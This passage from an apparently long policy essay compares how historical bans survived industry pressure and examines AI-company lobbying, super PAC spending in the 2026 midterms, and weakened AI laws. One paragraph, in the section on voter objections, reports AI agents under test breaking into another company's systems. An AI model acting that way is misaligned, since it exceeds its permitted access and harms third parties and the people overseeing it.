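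Prohibition lasted nearly 14 years. Repeal met its high threshold quickly because opinion changed across most of the country at once. Widespread evasion had helped to change opinion, and a reliable AI guardian would have prevented that evasion. Campaigners against a ban that nobody could break could not point to bootleggers or gang murders, although they could still promise jobs and revenue.

### Two ballot measures

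In 2022 online betting companies, including FanDuel and DraftKings, asked Californians to legalise online sports betting. They spent about $170 million on the measure, Proposition 27, which would have given most of the tax revenue to programmes for homeless people. The measure needed a simple majority to pass, but 82% voted against it.

Scattered voters who disliked gambling defeated the betting companies partly because Native American tribes, which own California's casinos, paid for the opposition's advertisements. The casinos earn billions of dollars a year, and the tribes spent even more than the betting companies did to protect them. Like the licensed builder that keeps its rivals out, the tribes were an incumbent defending a barrier to entry.

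As with deep-sea mining, companies that could not get permission from one authority have since looked for another that would give it. Prediction markets, which operate under federal rather than state rules, began offering contracts on sports results in 2025, including to Californians. DraftKings has opened its own prediction market, and some California tribes have sued one of its competitors.

When Florida voted on legalising recreational cannabis in 2024, almost no organised industry opposed it. Trulieve, the state's largest seller of medical cannabis, gave more than $140 million to the campaign for legalisation. Existing medical sellers would have been the first to enter the new market. Governor Ron DeSantis led the opposition and used state agencies to help it. The measure won 56% of the vote but failed because amendments to Florida's constitution need 60%, a threshold that voters adopted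 in 2006 with 58% in favour.

Trulieve was paying for a new petition within months. The threshold had blocked a measure backed by a wealthy company, but also by a majority of voters, many of whom had their own reasons for wanting legal cannabis. The same threshold applied whether a majority was sincere or the product of industry spending.

### The cases side by side

| Ban | Needed to lift it | Who stood to gain | What they did | How long it held |
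|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Three quarters of IWC members voting | Japan, Norway, Iceland | Recruited voters, used permits and objections, left | Since 1986, but Japan left in 2019 |
| International ivory trade | Two thirds of CITES parties voting | Southern African states, ivory traders | Asked for limited sales | Since 1990, with sales in 1999 and 2008 |
| Methyl bromide on farms in rich countries | Yearly approval of each exemption | Strawberry and tomato growers | Lobbied for delay, then applied for exemptions | Since 2005, with American exemptions until 2016 |
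| Mining in international waters | Consensus of the ISA's Council on mining rules | The Metals Company and its rivals | Used a sponsoring state, then turned to US law | Since 1994, with no commercial mining yet |
| Alcohol in the United States | Two thirds of Congress and three quarters of states | Drinkers, brewers, rich taxpayers | Paid for a repeal campaign | Nearly 14 years |
| Online sports betting in California | Half of voters | Betting companies | Spent $170 million, then used federal rules | Survived the 2022 vote |
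| Recreational cannabis in Florida | 60% of voters | Trulieve and other licensed sellers | Spent more than $140 million | Survived the 2024 vote |

Only one of these seven bans fell completely, but they are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often bans survive. Historians and journalists write about bans that people fought over for years, and rarely about bans that a committee quietly dropped or nobody challenged. Even in a random sample of seven, one repeal would be consistent with a true repeal rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The bans also differ greatly in age. The close state referendums that Freitas-Groff collected are a better guide to how long laws last, although few of them concerned anything as profitable as a new technology. The famous cases are more useful for showing how particular safeguards worked.

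A supermajority requirement changed the result in Florida. It may also have done so for whaling in 2006, although the anti-whaling countries would have recruited more members if a simple majority could have lifted the ban. In California and in the later ivory votes, the side seeking change had too little support for the threshold to matter, while the repeal of Prohibition had enough to meet even a three-quarters requirement. Supermajority requirements matter most when support for loosening is between a half and the required share, and a well-funded campaign might well raise support to that level.

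If support for lifting a ban keeps rising, a high threshold only delays the change. If support grows by half a percentage point a year, for example, requiring 60% instead of 50% would add 20 years, which could be valuable if researchers used that time to make the technology safe.

When an exemption expires, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to end it. If builders have a 70% chance of renewing a one-year exemption each time it runs out, it will last 3.3 years on average. A permanent exemption that the ban's defenders had a 5% chance of revoking each year would last 20 years on average. This difference depends on officials seriously considering refusal, which the International Seabed Authority's rules on extending contracts discourage. Expiry also helps only if the harm builds up gradually, as methyl bromide's damage to the ozone layer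 did, and not if one year's permission is enough for an irreversible release.

Leaving was the most effective tactic for Japan, and it may be for The Metals Company. It failed for ivory exporters because the buyers they needed had not left. An AI guardian would make leaving impossible, which would also remove the bargaining power that comes from threatening to leave.

Governments would know this before they agreed to such a guardian. Treaties often allow objections, reservations and withdrawal because some states would not join otherwise. A state that could never leave might insist on a veto over new restrictions, or on a lower threshold for loosening old ones. The negotiators could then prevent a withdrawal like Japan's but lose the three-quarters rule that had blocked Japan's attempts to loosen the ban.

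## Observed lobbying by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

If governments banned superintelligence, most would-be builders would probably come from today's AI companies, which have far more money at stake than whalers or strawberry growers did. Since 2023 these companies have lobbied over milder rules, such as duties to test their models and report accidents. This record is direct evidence of how they seek influence and who opposes them. It is weaker evidence about a ban, because the companies have mostly been resisting new rules, helped by the same status quo bias that would protect a ban once it was in place.

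### What policy experts noticed

Most lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in a position to observe it. The 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, were with congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

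Agenda-setting, or steering discussion towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings with legislators, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, came up in 10, and information management, in which companies choose what to reveal about their own systems, came up in nine.

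Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Some interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Raising the threshold is the same kind of change as a technical revision of a ban. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

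The interviews are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but poor evidence that they succeed. Many experts may mention a channel of influence only because it is easy to see. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also suggested 14 different goals for regulating AI, so anyone alleging capture would first have to argue for one account of the public interest over several others.

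### Counting influence in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to hyping a technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. About half the articles also contained an argument to justify the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

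The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They drew 25 from a collection experts had shared in a private forum, and 75 from Reuters coverage of the periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% of the first and 5% of the second.

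The labelling also depends on judgment. Two people labelled each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final list, but another team might have reached a different one.

Birhane and colleagues define capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. They count a company's disregard for copyright or privacy law as a mechanism of capture, whereas Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the company had changed the law or its enforcement.

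Even a perfect count of reported influence would not measure its effect, because a highly visible campaign that fails can generate dozens of articles while a private meeting that changes a definition may generate none. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes a similar warning against inferring cause. The list by Birhane and colleagues is useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

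### The money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US congressional elections were a better test, because both sides spent heavily and the results are public. Much of the money went through super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and support stricter rules. Public First's backers included Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

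Published totals for the two groups differ greatly. A syndicated report on NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, the latter based on Public First's own figures. But Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) found only $28.4 million of spending by Leading the Future in filings up to mid-October. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) gives $79 million for all AI super PACs together. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) counted spending on the primaries, and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) included the cryptocurrency industry.

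| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $28.4 million | Leading the Future, in filings to mid-October | Hashim and Irwin |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole campaign | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, congressional primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 seats in Congress | Stan |
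| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency companies | White |

The $54 million figure probably exceeds the $28.4 million figure because it includes money that counts of spending on congressional races leave out, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Late spending cannot easily explain the gap. The group had over $20 million in mid-October and just over $20 million after the election, so it would have needed large new donations to spend another $26 million. Public First's total probably also includes money those counts leave out, since the two groups' own totals add up to $117 million, well above the $79 million for all AI super PACs.

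### Why the win rates mislead

By early November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported (85%) had won, and two races were still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) had won. Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, which makes the industry's side look stronger in these figures. A group that supported 42 candidates with a 97% chance of winning and six with an even chance would expect about 44 winners, even if its money changed no votes.

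The industry did worse in competitive races. White counted twelve that drew AI or cryptocurrency money and had a known winner by the morning after the election. The side with most of that money lost nine of them. The count includes Public First and cryptocurrency groups, so it is not Leading the Future's own record. Cryptocurrency groups alone spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

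A safe candidate may still be worth supporting because the winner may be grateful, or at least willing to take a meeting. Kalla and Broockman found in an experiment that donors do get more access. But access did not guarantee agreement. The Florida candidate, Byron Donalds, won and came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed. The group also gave $200,000 in support to a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

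### The defeat of Alex Bores

The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan and lost in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

The better-funded side lost, so it is hard to call this a victory for wealth. Under Tullock's lottery model, Bores would have had about a 65% chance of winning if each dollar had bought the same influence, although a single race cannot test such a model. The result was not much of a policy victory for Leading the Future either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

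Leading the Future may have wanted to frighten other politicians more than to decide who would represent Manhattan. A legislator who had watched the race might decide not to pursue AI regulation, and that effect would not show up in any election result. But the race also drew more money to the other side, just as rich challengers tended to attract rich opponents in Baumgartner and colleagues' study. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's employees. Another large donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the group in October.

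### South Carolina and the Democratic wave

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. White and NDTV Profit put the industry's spending for Graham at about $4.1 million, while Stan gives $4.8 million from two linked super PACs. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives only the roughly $2 million from the network's Republican arm.

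Graham might have lost without any AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and won states that Republicans had long controlled. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national political climate that was strongly unfavorable to Republicans. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI but has many other political aims, spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race.

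Results for candidates backed by AI safety groups also suggest that party mattered a great deal. Stan cites a finding by *Fortune* that most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI group supported them. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 helping a Republican win his primary, but he then lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for siding with the industry on regulation, Republicans backed by safety groups should have done noticeably better than those backed by the industry.

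### What voters objected to

AI was still an important issue in the 2026 midterms. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought it would harm society more than help it. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in the same poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures restricting data centres or related construction. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms.

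These polls do not show how many votes the issue changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were not voters' most important issue, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but voted Republican anyway. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) drew on an August survey of 1,000 Americans. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and some of that gap remained after adjusting for party and ideology. But people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may also have turned against the data centres he promoted.

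Events that summer pushed public opinion the same way. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and further incidents followed. Hashim and Irwin think these incidents made Leading the Future's positions untenable. The incidents, the arguments over data centres and the swing to the Democrats all came in the same few months, so nobody can say how effective the industry's spending would have been without them.

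People's reasons for opposing data centres are grounds for caution about a ban. In the August survey, 28% of opponents mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% their utility bills, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. People notice noise and higher bills without a campaign to inform them, but a successful ban on superintelligence would leave them no comparable nuisance to notice.

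Abdul El-Sayed, who called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, won Michigan's Senate seat. He was a Democrat in a strongly Democratic year, so his victory does not prove that the proposal won him votes, but the proposal did not keep him from winning.

### Who paid to defend the public

To overcome free riding, the public's side relied on Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other wealthy people worried about AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI employees, rather than on millions of small donations. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to the group, on condition that none of it went to elections. That condition limits Anthropic's role in elections less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

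Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, came closer to the kind of organisation Olson thought would be difficult to form. It announced $1.65 million in new donations in October and spent heavily against some of Leading the Future's candidates. It was much smaller than Public First.

Critics accuse Anthropic of entry-barrier capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the company was using fear to pursue regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushing to protect people from AI may hand influence to dominant companies, because officials depend on those companies for expertise. Rules can also favour large firms without mentioning them. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for one with $50 million.

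There are several replies to the charge of regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes central regulation of AI, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought such barriers hardly matter when training a leading model already costs a billion dollars. Some of the accusers also have their own interests. Andreessen, for example, warned of regulatory capture in AI before he helped fund Leading the Future.

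The better test of capture is what the rules require. California's AI safety law of 2025, which Anthropic endorsed, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it does little to keep out start-ups. It could still hurt Anthropic's large rivals. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because complying would cost them little and competitors would have to adopt the same practices. This would not be capture if an informed public also wanted those practices.

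A ban would probably break up this alliance. Anthropic supports rules on how companies build advanced AI, but a ban on superintelligence would stop every company, including Anthropic, from building it. The public would then lose one of its richest allies, and Anthropic might even oppose it. The public might also gain allies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry among the established groups whose interests AI threatens. Some of these groups might pay to defend a ban on AI that could replace them, though they would have less reason to defend a ban on a dangerous pathogen.

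### Changes that attracted less attention

Several rules became weaker without much public argument while the campaigns were under way. The EU's AI Act was due to impose strict requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, in August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, then proposed a delay that November. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law delaying the requirements took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It postponed the main requirements to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028.

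The delay followed the industry's request, but it also had a practical reason: the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had suggested in 2024 that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies. If so, the industry would have helped create the reason for the delay, but one anonymous suggestion is very weak evidence.

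The same EU law banned AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent. Earlier in the year, xAI's chatbot, Grok, had caused widespread anger by producing such images. Legislators thus tightened the law on an issue voters had heard about while postponing rules that few voters knew much about.

American states have followed a similar path. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and face lawsuits if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, which came from the same legislator, Scott Wiener, mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act also became milder after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul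 negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Companies that accept a modest law may be helping to pass it or helping to replace a stricter one. The California case supports both readings. Newsom might have vetoed the second bill as well without support from at least one large developer. But a company that endorses only the milder version makes it easier for politicians to go no further.

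Leading the Future and its donors wanted to go further and override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year suspension of state AI regulation in a budget bill. State officials from both parties protested, and the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. A president cannot repeal a state's laws, and those of California and New York remained in place, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI regulation.

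Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case shows what can happen when a company has the power to amend its own restrictions, though it was not regulatory capture because no regulator was involved.

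Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would be left in the lead. This reasoning is consistent with its support for laws that also bind its rivals. But in the same year, the public's side depended on money from a company that had decided competition made its own safety promise too hard to keep.

### Whether business wins when few people are watching

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation for this mixture of defeats and successes. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public paid little attention to the issue. Politicians then had little to gain from learning about it, so they deferred to managers' expertise and left decisions to small working groups. When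 the public began to care, politicians had a reason to oppose business, and its lobbying became much less effective.

The table applies his idea to AI. The levels of attention are rough judgments of how closely the general public followed each decision, since specialists followed all of them closely.

| Decision | Public attention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's stricter bill, 2024 | High | Vetoed, as several large developers wanted |
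| Ten-year suspension of state laws, 2025 | High | Senate rejected it 99 to 1 |
| Changes to New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Low | Much smaller fines |
| Federal order against state laws, 2025 | High | Industry gained the president's help |
| EU delay of high-risk duties, 2026 | Low | Industry gained 12 to 16 months |
| Competitive congressional races, 2026 | High | Most industry-backed candidates lost |
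| Ballot measures on data centres, 2026 | High | 40 of 41 restrictions passed |

Companies got much of what they wanted in both quiet cases, but in only two of the five loud ones. That fits Culpepper's theory, though seven hand-picked cases cannot confirm it. Journalists and campaigners also tend to discover quiet decisions that the industry has won, because a company has no reason to publicize a request that officials quietly refused.

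Evidence from public comments fits the theory less well. If businesses win quiet contests through expertise, they should be supplying much of the technical evidence regulators receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments about AI that organisations and individuals had sent to American federal agencies. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and university comments cited research about eight times as often. However, trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed argument to them.

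Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators by controlling information. They measured what people cited, not what officials believed, and a company that can get a private meeting may not need a well-documented comment. Still, the finding suggests that a formal, open procedure gives other groups a real chance to supply evidence. An amendment body that accepted evidence only in published submissions would reduce builders' advantage.

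Public attention did not save the stricter California bill in 2024 or prevent the order against state laws in 2025. In both cases one person could decide without a further vote, the governor by vetoing the bill and the president by issuing an executive order. The industry's clearest defeats came when a hundred senators or thousands of voters had to decide. Public attention may therefore protect a ban better when many members of the amendment body must vote on each change than when a Director-General can decide most changes alone.

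The industry still benefits from status quo bias. After the midterms, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that no AI regulation could pass the Senate without 60 votes. The group therefore needs only 41 of the 100 senators to block a new law, however unpopular the industry becomes.
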